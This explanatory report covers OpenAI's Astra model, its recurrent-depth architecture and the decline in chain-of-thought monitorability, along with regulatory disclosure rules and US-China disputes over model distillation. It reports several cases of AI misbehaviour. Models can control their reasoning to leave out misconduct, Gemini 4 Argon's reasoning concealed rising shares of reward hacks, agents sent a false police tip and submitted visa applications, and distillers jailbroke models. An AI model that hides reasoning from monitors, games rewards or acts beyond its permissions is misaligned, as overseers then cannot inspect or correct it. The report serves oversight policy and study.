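In March 2026, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The Astra system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI also tested whether its models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, an ability it calls controllability. A model that can do this might be able to leave evidence of misbehaviour out of its chain of thought. On chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking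 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra. It estimated the longest maths problems Astra could solve without written reasoning, measured by how long a person would need to solve them. Mowshowitz puts the result at about 30 minutes, but he would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. It had little time and did not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent.

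OpenAI attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper, had since moved from the British institute to OpenAI, where he was investigating the cause. He said the company did not believe that architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought was responsible. He also said that monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions still worked reliably. Mowshowitz doubted OpenAI's explanation because the drop was much larger than earlier trends would predict, and because at least one known change in architecture would also tend to cause a drop.

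Mowshowitz's doubt is reasonable, but the loops may not have caused the drop, since Astra also differed from Sol in size and training. As he notes, the news is worse if OpenAI is right, because a firm could remove the loops but could hardly avoid a problem that comes with every more capable model.

### The November study

OpenAI published a fuller account on November 10. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki as one of its four senior advisers, uses two proxies for monitorability instead of measuring it directly. They are how capable a model is when it writes no chain of thought, and controllability.

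The researchers found that models reasoned better without writing when their base model (the model after pre-training) had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

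The perplexity result supports what Pachocki said in September, since ordinary improvements in pre-training are enough to cause part of the problem. The architecture result limits how far anyone can take his statement. Monitoring could be getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, with some architectures making it harder still. draganover (2026) reads the evidence this way in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles further evidence that better base models do more without writing out their reasoning, and says looped transformers can add to the effect.

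OpenAI calls its proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and a model that can control its chain of thought on request may never use that ability to hide anything. High scores show that concealment is becoming possible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

The decline may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its subsequent answer. This improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, for instance because training had compressed them. However, those losses came from training rather than a deeper architecture, and monitorability might be harder to restore in a model that no longer needs to write down some of its reasoning.

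### Did rivals follow?

By early December, no leading rival had publicly confirmed using recurrent depth in a flagship model or publicly promised not to. Yicai reported, without naming a source, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar techniques. Such discussions do not mean that either company was close to adopting the techniques, and they would be natural at companies whose researchers had co-written the 2025 warning.

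Individual researchers were more forthcoming than their employers. Nanda, speaking for himself, called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and said that losing it would be a major tragedy. According to draganover, Anthropic and OpenAI are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. Anthropic may be preparing for a decline it expects anyway, and the discussions don't show what architecture it uses.

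Chinese developers seem to have said nothing about recurrent depth. The accusations that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled Astra are not evidence that either company uses it, since distillation does not transfer an architecture. Either company could build a looped model from the published papers, and outsiders might not notice unless the company described it or released the weights.

Google's disclosures show that a firm can lose monitorability without changing its architecture, which a rule covering only recurrent depth would miss. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the chain of thought. At the start, the model's reasoning left out 11.2% of its "reward hacks", meaning cases where it cheated to get a good score. By the end, it left out 36.4%.

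### What governments did

No government or regulator publicly responded to OpenAI's use of recurrent depth. None announced an inquiry, publicly asked OpenAI to explain the method, or proposed a rule on it. Officials may have raised it with the company in private.

Britain came closest to acting, since its institute tested Astra. Those tests were part of OpenAI's evaluation of the new model and covered what Astra could do, not whether OpenAI should have used recurrent depth. Several of the institute's researchers had signed the 2025 paper, so people inside the British government understood the risk well before the leak.

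The 2025 paper had asked for reports on monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the EU's code of practice, such reports go to the AI Office. The office might therefore have learned more than the public did, but it announced no action, and neither did the US or Chinese governments.

### What people proposed instead

Many of the proposals came from OpenAI staff. Korbak hoped the leading firms would jointly commit never to train a frontier-scale model that was recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted shared bounds on monitorability. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published five days after the leak, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He wanted mandatory safety standards for continued development and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies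 or international bodies could enforce them.

OpenAI's formal commitment is much looser. The Astra system card states that the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. The card does not specify the limit, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had crossed it.

Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who had joined OpenAI, argued that the episode showed the need for legally required audits. He complained that people were trying to settle a technical question on social media with almost no facts, and compared them to investors arguing about a company's finances without audited accounts. He wanted independent experts to examine architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public.

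Redwood Research outlined what such an examination might include. It would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Companies would report the depth of these models and let outside experts review their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months. They would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. Reviewers would not need to see the architecture, since interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements might be enough.

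Under one part of Redwood's proposal, a company would measure how much a new method improves a model's ability without written reasoning, and compare that with the improvement in its overall ability. If ability without written reasoning improved disproportionately, that would suggest the method itself was making the model harder to monitor. If OpenAI published this comparison for Astra's loops, outsiders could judge Korbak's account. The proposal is addressed to companies, though, and creates no legal duty.

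The legal argument appeared on November 18 in Lawfare, a law and national security publication. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability, roughly people's ability to examine what a system is doing, because unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They start from that year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack and a case in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

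The incidents are good evidence that investigators need a readable record, at least until they have something better. But legislators cannot work out from them how much unwritten reasoning is too much. Korbak wanted a commitment against recurrent models and said that Astra was not one, although OpenAI accepts that Astra uses a limited amount of recurrent depth. Any rule would have to set the number of loops, or the amount of depth, above which a model is forbidden.

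## What can a regulator learn about a secret method, and whom may it tell?

The EU's AI Office can require a company to explain an architectural choice such as Astra's loops. China's internet regulator can too, under rules that mainly concern what AI services present to the public. The US government relies on voluntary arrangements, which focus more on dangerous abilities and accidents than on training. None of the three can freely pass a company's secrets to the others.

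| Rules | Do they reach methods? | Do they apply before release? | May officials tell a foreign regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, on request | Mostly not | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes, if inspectors ask | Yes, for services offered to the public | The rules provide no route |
| US federal testing | Not in any published terms | Yes, if the company agrees | The terms are unpublished |
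| California's SB 53 | No | Partly, for risks from internal use | The law lists only American recipients |
| White House Accord | Not directly, though auditors may see them | Yes, but reports go to the company's board | Officials do not receive the reports |

### The European Union

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on each model. Annex XI lists what the documentation must include, such as the model's architecture, the number of its weights and the amount of computation used to train it. Providers must also describe their "training methodologies and techniques" and their main design choices, and give the reasons for those choices.

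For a model with recurrent depth, the company would have to record that some layers run more than once and explain why it chose this design. It could truthfully give efficiency as the reason, and Annex XI does not require it to list drawbacks. But providers of the riskiest models must also include their evaluation results, which could show that the design made the model harder to monitor, if the company tested for that.

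Companies must provide this information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which leaves room to argue about how much detail is required. A sentence or two on the loops might be enough, and would not teach an engineer how to train such a model. The company keeps the file and hands it over when the AI Office asks, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The office must make a request, but it can ask for the whole file without suspecting a particular method.

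Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand further information to check that a company is complying, and if the documents are not enough, it can examine the model itself, including the source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The main gap is timing, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A company could therefore use a new method internally for months before it had to describe the method to anyone. Developers of very large models must notify the Commission sooner, within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, but that notice covers the model's size, not its training method.

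An efficient method can also take a model out of the documentation rules altogether. Companies that release a model under an open licence, with its weights and architecture, are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of training computation is six calculations for each weight in use, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 were 37 billion weights in use and 14.8 trillion tokens:

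6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the threshold. DeepSeek published its methods anyway, but another developer could release its weights and architecture and keep the training recipe secret. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, which would end the exemption.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act meant mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not change Annex XI.

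The AI Act's *Article 78* requires the AI Office to protect the information it obtains, including trade secrets such as source code. Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

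### China

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies whose services could influence public opinion to file the type of algorithm, its area of use and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launch. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI add a security assessment, and in practice companies register before they open a service to the public.

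The technical standard behind registration mainly covers whether the training data is legal and whether the model gives forbidden answers, so a company could probably pass without describing a new architecture in any detail. Inspectors can demand more under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which obliges a company to explain, on request, where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work. That wording is broad enough to cover recurrent depth or a new system of rewards.

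The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do not cover a method used only internally, much as the AI Act does not. Officials must keep any business secrets they learn confidential. The Measures have no equivalent of the EU's provision on sharing with foreign regulators. Under China's Data Security Law, companies also need official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement agency. A foreign regulator would in effect have to ask Beijing, and the answer would probably depend on relations between the two governments.

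### The United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. The order disclaims any authority to require licences or permits for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans.

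The order covers models based on what they can do. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency were to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set the level at which the framework covers a model. A new method could bring a model under review by making it better at hacking, but the tests would give officials no reason to review a model that the method had only made harder to monitor.

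Outsiders cannot check what else the government asks, because the White House has kept the framework secret. It finalised the text in August and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen advocacy groups asked for the framework to be published. They accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential, but wanted to see the standards and requirements, and warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would favour those companies. The secrecy also prevents foreign regulators from knowing what information Washington holds and might be able to share.

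CAISI's testing agreements with developers are also voluntary and give it little information about training. The Trade Secrets Act, a federal criminal statute, forbids government employees to disclose companies' trade secrets unless the law authorises it. CAISI would therefore need legal authority or the developer's consent to describe a secret method to a foreign regulator.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board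 receives the reports.

An auditor might well have to learn about a method to judge whether the controls on a model work. Under the Accord, however, that knowledge goes to the company's directors. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements.

The companies set dates for these steps at a meeting on December 3. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said they agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by December 31. They will also announce a plan for technical controls by then, and they promise to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. They only "aim" to hold the first board review by that January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline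 for finishing their work.

In October, the task force that oversees the Accord told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). An Anthropic model had prompted the order by submitting visa applications during testing. A company can report such an incident without saying how it trained the model.

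California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish their plan for handling catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send a state office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some unreleased models that the EU's documentation duty does not. None of these documents has to describe a training method, and companies may black out trade secrets in what they publish. State officials may forward incident reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but the law does not mention sharing them with foreign governments.

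The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York has also passed legislation on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If that override covered SB 53, the voluntary federal arrangements would matter more.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Some outside evaluators will work inside AI companies while models are still in training, so they could see more of a method than officials do. How much they can tell anyone else depends on their contracts.

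OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12, 2026 that independent evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company's formal offer, made ten days later, was vaguer. OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before release. It was in talks with groups including Redwood Research and METR, the two organisations that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. But it named no partner and set out no terms of access, and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work.

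Anthropic had already named an evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic is to pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist.

Reuters reported on October 13, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two AI companies at once. Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, though one source said that Anthropic's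 talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

Anthropic replied that the evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. Anthropic reserves the right to approve a new evaluator's reports until the evaluator is familiar with Anthropic's models. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers when the cuts were large.

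That arrangement may be good enough for most tests, but it works badly when the method itself affects safety, because the secret detail is then part of the finding. An evaluator might be allowed to publish that a model had become harder to monitor but not that recurrent depth was the cause. The AI Office could ask the company for the unredacted report if it needed one to check compliance, while American officials would have to rely on the company's willingness to share it.

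### The case for keeping regulators out

The companies' fear of evaluators applies to regulators too. A hacker, a careless official or an employee who later joins a rival could expose what a regulator knows. A regulator that held the methods of several leading companies would also be an unusually attractive target for foreign spies.

A leak from a regulator would do more damage in AI than in many other regulated industries. A drug company usually has a patent that still protects its product after a rival reads the regulator's file. AI companies rely heavily on secrecy, which they cannot restore after a leak.

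Those who favour disclosure answer that telling a regulator is different from telling the public. According to a critique of the AI Act on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), publication can expose a company to reverse engineering and competitive harm, but confidential disclosure reaches only specific authorities, under strict legal obligations. The critique's objection is that the Act fails to separate the two. That seems too harsh on the rules for general-purpose models, since companies give their Annex XI documents to officials and don't have to publish them.

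American drug law has barred officials from revealing companies' trade secrets since 1938, as Kilic recounts. A government can therefore require companies to disclose secrets to a regulator and forbid the regulator to reveal them, though the drug law doesn't show how well an AI regulator would protect those secrets from a foreign intelligence service.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit the detail regulators keep, but a much weaker reason to tell them nothing, because they can often do their job without knowing the full method. To judge recurrent depth, an official would mostly need to know how far the loops extend the model's reasoning and how they affect monitoring. Officials could also read the most sensitive documents at the company. Article 78 already has a similar rule for police and immigration authorities that develop their own high-risk AI systems. The documentation stays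 on the authorities' premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it or take a copy.

### What trade-secret law allows

A company cannot avoid a disclosure duty simply by calling its method a trade secret. TRIPS barely addresses exceptions to the protection of secret information, and Kilic interprets this as leaving governments considerable freedom. Article 39 creates no exclusive right, so its drafters did not need to list exceptions to one. Article 8 also allows members to adopt measures that promote the public interest in important sectors, if they are consistent with the rest of the agreement.

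TRIPS requires governments to protect data that companies submit to them only if it is test data on new pharmaceuticals or farm chemicals. It has no equivalent clause for AI training methods, so a company worried about what a regulator will do with its secrets must rely mainly on national or EU law.

In 1984 the US Supreme Court decided a case brought by Monsanto, which had submitted safety data on pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency. Monsanto argued that the agency would be taking its property by disclosing the data. The court agreed that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation for revealing one improperly. But it rejected Monsanto's broader claim. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a company "can hardly" complain of a taking if it knows the conditions and hands over its data to gain the advantages of registration.

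Congress could probably use the same approach for AI methods, and let an agency share them with named foreign regulators. The rule would be easier to defend in court if Congress wrote it before the government collected the information. Congress might also have to offer developers something in return. Monsanto got permission to sell pesticides, but AI developers currently need no such permission, because the June order rules out licences for AI models.

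Employees are another possible source. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who confidentially report illegal activity to the authorities, but it gives little help to an engineer who thinks a legal method is dangerous. SB 53 is more useful here because it also protects certain employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe.

### A worked example

Suppose an American company, A, sells a model in the EU and gives the AI Office documentation describing a new training method that makes the model much better at long tasks. A regulator outside the EU then notices that B, a developer in its own country, has released a model that is also unusually good at long tasks. The regulator suspects B of copying and asks the AI Office whether the two methods match.

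The AI Office can point the other regulator to anything A has published. To share more, it needs a confidentiality arrangement with that regulator's country. Without one, even answering "yes" is a problem, because the other regulator has described B's method in its question, so a yes would reveal exactly what A does.

If an arrangement exists, the AI Office may share necessary information but does not have to. Article 78 does not specify what the information must be necessary for. The case for sharing is strong if the method makes models harder to monitor, since both regulators would then face the same risk, but weak if the only issue is whether B cheated A, which is a commercial dispute. The AI Office also could not demand extra details from A just to help with the foreign inquiry, because it can request information only to exercise its own powers under the Act.

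A more limited option is a warning. Article 78 preserves the authorities' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could presumably tell its counterpart that a type of training seems to weaken monitoring, without naming A or explaining how the training works. Lawyers could argue about how specific such a warning may be, but if it could include the method itself, the requirement for a confidentiality arrangement would have little purpose.

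A could also consent to sharing its method with a foreign government to help catch a copier. But it would be trusting that government with the method when the suspected company there might not have it after all.

Sharing would be easier if the second regulator were a national authority in the EU, because it would have the same duty to protect trade secrets. If A had given its documents to the Chinese regulator, the Interim Measures would provide no procedure for answering the question. In the United States, officials might never have received a description of the method.

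Even a perfect match would not prove copying. A would have to sue B, probably in B's own country, and show that B obtained the secret dishonestly. The useful evidence would be B's dated experiment records, its recruitment of A's staff or signs of a break-in. Little of that appears in technical documentation. The second regulator may be able to get B's records under its own law, but they are likely to contain B's trade secrets, so the regulator might be unable to show them to A.

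## How have the United States and China negotiated over copying?

American officials have complained about Chinese distillation since April 2026, publicly and privately. The only publicly known detailed exchange took place in July, when officials from the two countries met in Chengdu, China. In September the governments also set up a dialogue on AI, but public accounts of it cover accidents, testing and human control of the technology, and don't mention copying.

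### The White House memo

The companies complained first. In February, OpenAI warned US lawmakers about DeepSeek, and Anthropic published accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to press reports cited in Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). The forum had never listed such sharing among its public aims.

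On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent a memo on "adversarial distillation" to the heads of federal agencies. He accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He wrote that they had hidden behind tens of thousands of proxy accounts and had jailbroken the models, or tricked them into ignoring their restrictions, to expose proprietary information. He accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the industry.

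Kratsios was writing to his own government. According to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026), he promised that the administration would share information about the campaigns, help companies coordinate and develop best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. The information shared with American companies would include intelligence on distillers' tactics, according to Axios. Only the promise to explore measures could directly hurt a Chinese company, and he named no penalty.

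The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, along with bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

### The cable and the demarche

On April 24 the State Department sent a cable to American diplomatic posts around the world. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that the department told diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" with foreign officials. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Its stated purpose was to warn about the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to prepare for possible follow-up.

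As part of its warning, the department repeated Kratsios's argument that distilled models only appear to match the originals, and said that their makers deliberately strip out security protections. A government choosing a model for its own ministries might care about both points even if it had no sympathy for OpenAI or Anthropic. It would also consider the price. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on the day of the cable and charged $3.48 per million output tokens for the larger version, far less than American companies charged for similar models.

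The department sent a separate request to Beijing for a demarche, or formal protest, to the Chinese government. The text does not seem to be public, so it is unclear what the Americans asked China to do. It is also unclear whether China answered directly.

China's embassy in Washington had already responded to the White House, speaking of "baseless allegations" and saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Uren quotes the embassy as calling the accusations "pure slander". Chinese officials in Chengdu defended distillation as a technique, but these embassy remarks only denied wrongdoing.

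### The May summit

President Trump met President Xi Jinping of China in Beijing in May, and the two governments agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. They had announced few details by July, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Concern about AI had grown in both countries since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. That concern seems a more likely reason for the talks than the dispute over copying.

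Some former American officials thought the talks would be useful even if they produced no agreement. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. An American official who raises distillation with Chinese regulators can likewise learn where they draw the line, even if they promise nothing, which is roughly what happened in Chengdu.

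### What was said in Chengdu?

In July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that they were concerned about developers collecting output from leading American models, and warned that some of this activity could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique for developing AI. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

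Reuters reported the exchange on November 17, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Three people familiar with the discussions described the American warning, but only one US official described the Chinese reply. The Commerce Department and the Cyberspace Administration of China did not respond to requests for comment. A Chinese participant might remember a firmer refusal, or an offer that the Americans failed to take up. Still, the official's account is believable, because someone who only wanted to make China look bad would have had little reason to mention that China was open to acting.

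The American warning was fairly narrow because it stated only that "some" activities "could" be theft. Kratsios had already accepted that distillation can be legitimate, and the Chinese officials now accepted that some conduct might be theft. The two sides therefore agreed on more than their public statements suggested, but they had not settled which of the Chinese companies' actions counted as theft or who would decide.

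The Chinese answer was more useful than the embassy's denial in April because it left something to negotiate, but it committed China to very little that was new. TRIPS already obliges China to offer a remedy when someone obtains a trade secret dishonestly, so a promise to act against theft adds almost nothing until the two governments agree on what theft means in this case.

A concrete commitment might have involved investigating accusations like Anthropic's that MiniMax questioned Claude through fraudulent accounts. A Chinese regulator would need to identify the accounts from Anthropic's records and find out from MiniMax whether it trained on Claude's answers. China's rules on generative AI already let inspectors ask a company where its training data came from, so the regulator could compare MiniMax's response with Anthropic's records.

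Each side would give something up. Anthropic would have to reveal part of how it detects distillation, which might help the next company avoid detection. The Chinese regulator would be collecting evidence against a leading domestic company at the request of a rival government. It would have to keep any business secrets it found confidential, but it could still tell the Americans whether it had found a violation. Neither side appears to have suggested such an arrangement.

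The meeting also did not quiet the public argument. Washington's accusation about Kimi K3 and the Chinese commerce ministry's counter-accusation came in the same month.

### September's accusations and the talks in New York

In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive, targeted distillation on an industrial scale. American AI companies were giving the authorities similar warnings, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. It had answered earlier accusations with denials and accusations of its own.

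On September 4, Reuters reported that the two governments also planned to discuss AI risks later that month, according to *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. These would be the first formal talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term. The Chengdu exchange, which was still secret, apparently did not count as formal AI talks. When a reporter asked about the plan on September 7, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI.

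The delegations met in New York on September 20. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American one, according to China Daily's *China, US delegations hold trade talks in New York* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

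Four days after the meeting, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng and Bessent had conducted it as part of the regular trade consultations. The proposal that became public concerned incidents, although the setting would have suited a discussion of copying, since trade negotiators often discuss intellectual property. Commerce officials, who had raised distillation in Chengdu, were not leading the talks.

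### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On September 26, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the two results on AI: the governments would hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

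The short announcement did not define "incident". An American official could argue that millions of fraudulent exchanges with an AI model are an AI-related incident, but China would probably disagree. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese state-media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, gives the examples of a model that gets out of control or escapes. Both countries would want a quick warning of such an event, but the country accused of copying would gain little from receiving a complaint through an emergency channel.

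Yuyuan Tantian also listed three possible subjects for November. The governments could agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They could settle details of the incident channel, such as which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a country doesn't report. They could also bring more countries into discussions of AI governance. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the outlet that time was very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

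Bessent described a similar agenda in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither his list nor the Chinese one included distillation or training methods. Talks about testing could raise methods indirectly, since officials comparing their tests might have to discuss whether a model's chain of thought shows what it is really doing. That question would concern recurrent depth much more than copying.

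### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the November round took place. In early October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese business publication, still described the next round as planned for that month. It proposed that the governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

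Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. Bessent had said their meeting would advance the AI dialogue, and he went to China for it, so the governments may regard the summit as part of the November round. Officials may also have met privately, but there seems to be no public agenda or list of participants for a separate meeting.

Bessent's main announcement on AI after Shenzhen was that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He did not report any agreement on distillation.

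This kind of outcome may arise because leaders start with relatively easy subjects to show results and build trust, as George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, suggests in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). His example of an easy subject was farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chip controls. Human control over weapons also seems easier to agree on than copying, because each leader can endorse it without admitting that his country's companies did anything wrong. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

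### What exactly is the complaint?

The American complaint combines several accusations that call for different remedies. Suppose a Chinese developer opens 1,000 accounts under false names, asks Claude two million questions, and trains its own model on the answers. An American official could object to the training, the breach of Anthropic's terms, the false names, or the loss of something valuable that belonged to Anthropic.

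An objection to the training itself would lead to a rule against distillation. Almost nobody wants a general ban, because American companies routinely distil their own models. A narrower ban on distilling other companies' models without permission would still cover some well-known American work. Fudan University cites Alpaca and Vicuna, which researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built using material from OpenAI's GPT models.

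If the problem is that the developer broke the terms of service, which are a contract, Anthropic can close the accounts and perhaps sue for damages. A Chinese regulator could reasonably reply that enforcing an American company's contracts is not its job. A contract also normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and a developer that buys records of other customers' exchanges may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Martindale describes buying these records as harder to stop than direct attacks.

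Opening the accounts under false names may be fraud. Prosecutors could charge the people who did it without first proving that Anthropic owned Claude's answers. China could punish such fraud without conceding that distillation is wrong, so this is the easiest complaint for it to accept. But the penalty might be small compared with what the developer gained, since a fine would still leave it with a better model.

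A finding of intellectual-property theft could lead to much larger damages, or to a court order barring the developer from using what it took. It would also let American officials cite China's duties under TRIPS. These advantages may explain why the officials spoke of theft in Chengdu. But theft is hard to prove, and Fudan University finds no clear legal precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property.

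A trade-secret claim would be difficult because Anthropic sells Claude's answers to customers. The claim would be stronger if the developer had used jailbreaking to extract something Anthropic hides from customers, such as confidential instructions to the model. Kratsios accused the distillers of using jailbreaking to expose proprietary information. Copyright probably offers less help, because American law requires a human author and Claude wrote the answers.

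### Have American companies done the same?

American companies' own conduct weakens the claim that learning from someone else's material is theft, because they trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Fudan University notes that a group of authors sued Anthropic for allegedly downloading about seven million pirated books. In June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, an exception to copyright. If a company may learn from a book it has bought, it is hard to see why it should be theft to learn from an answer it has paid for.

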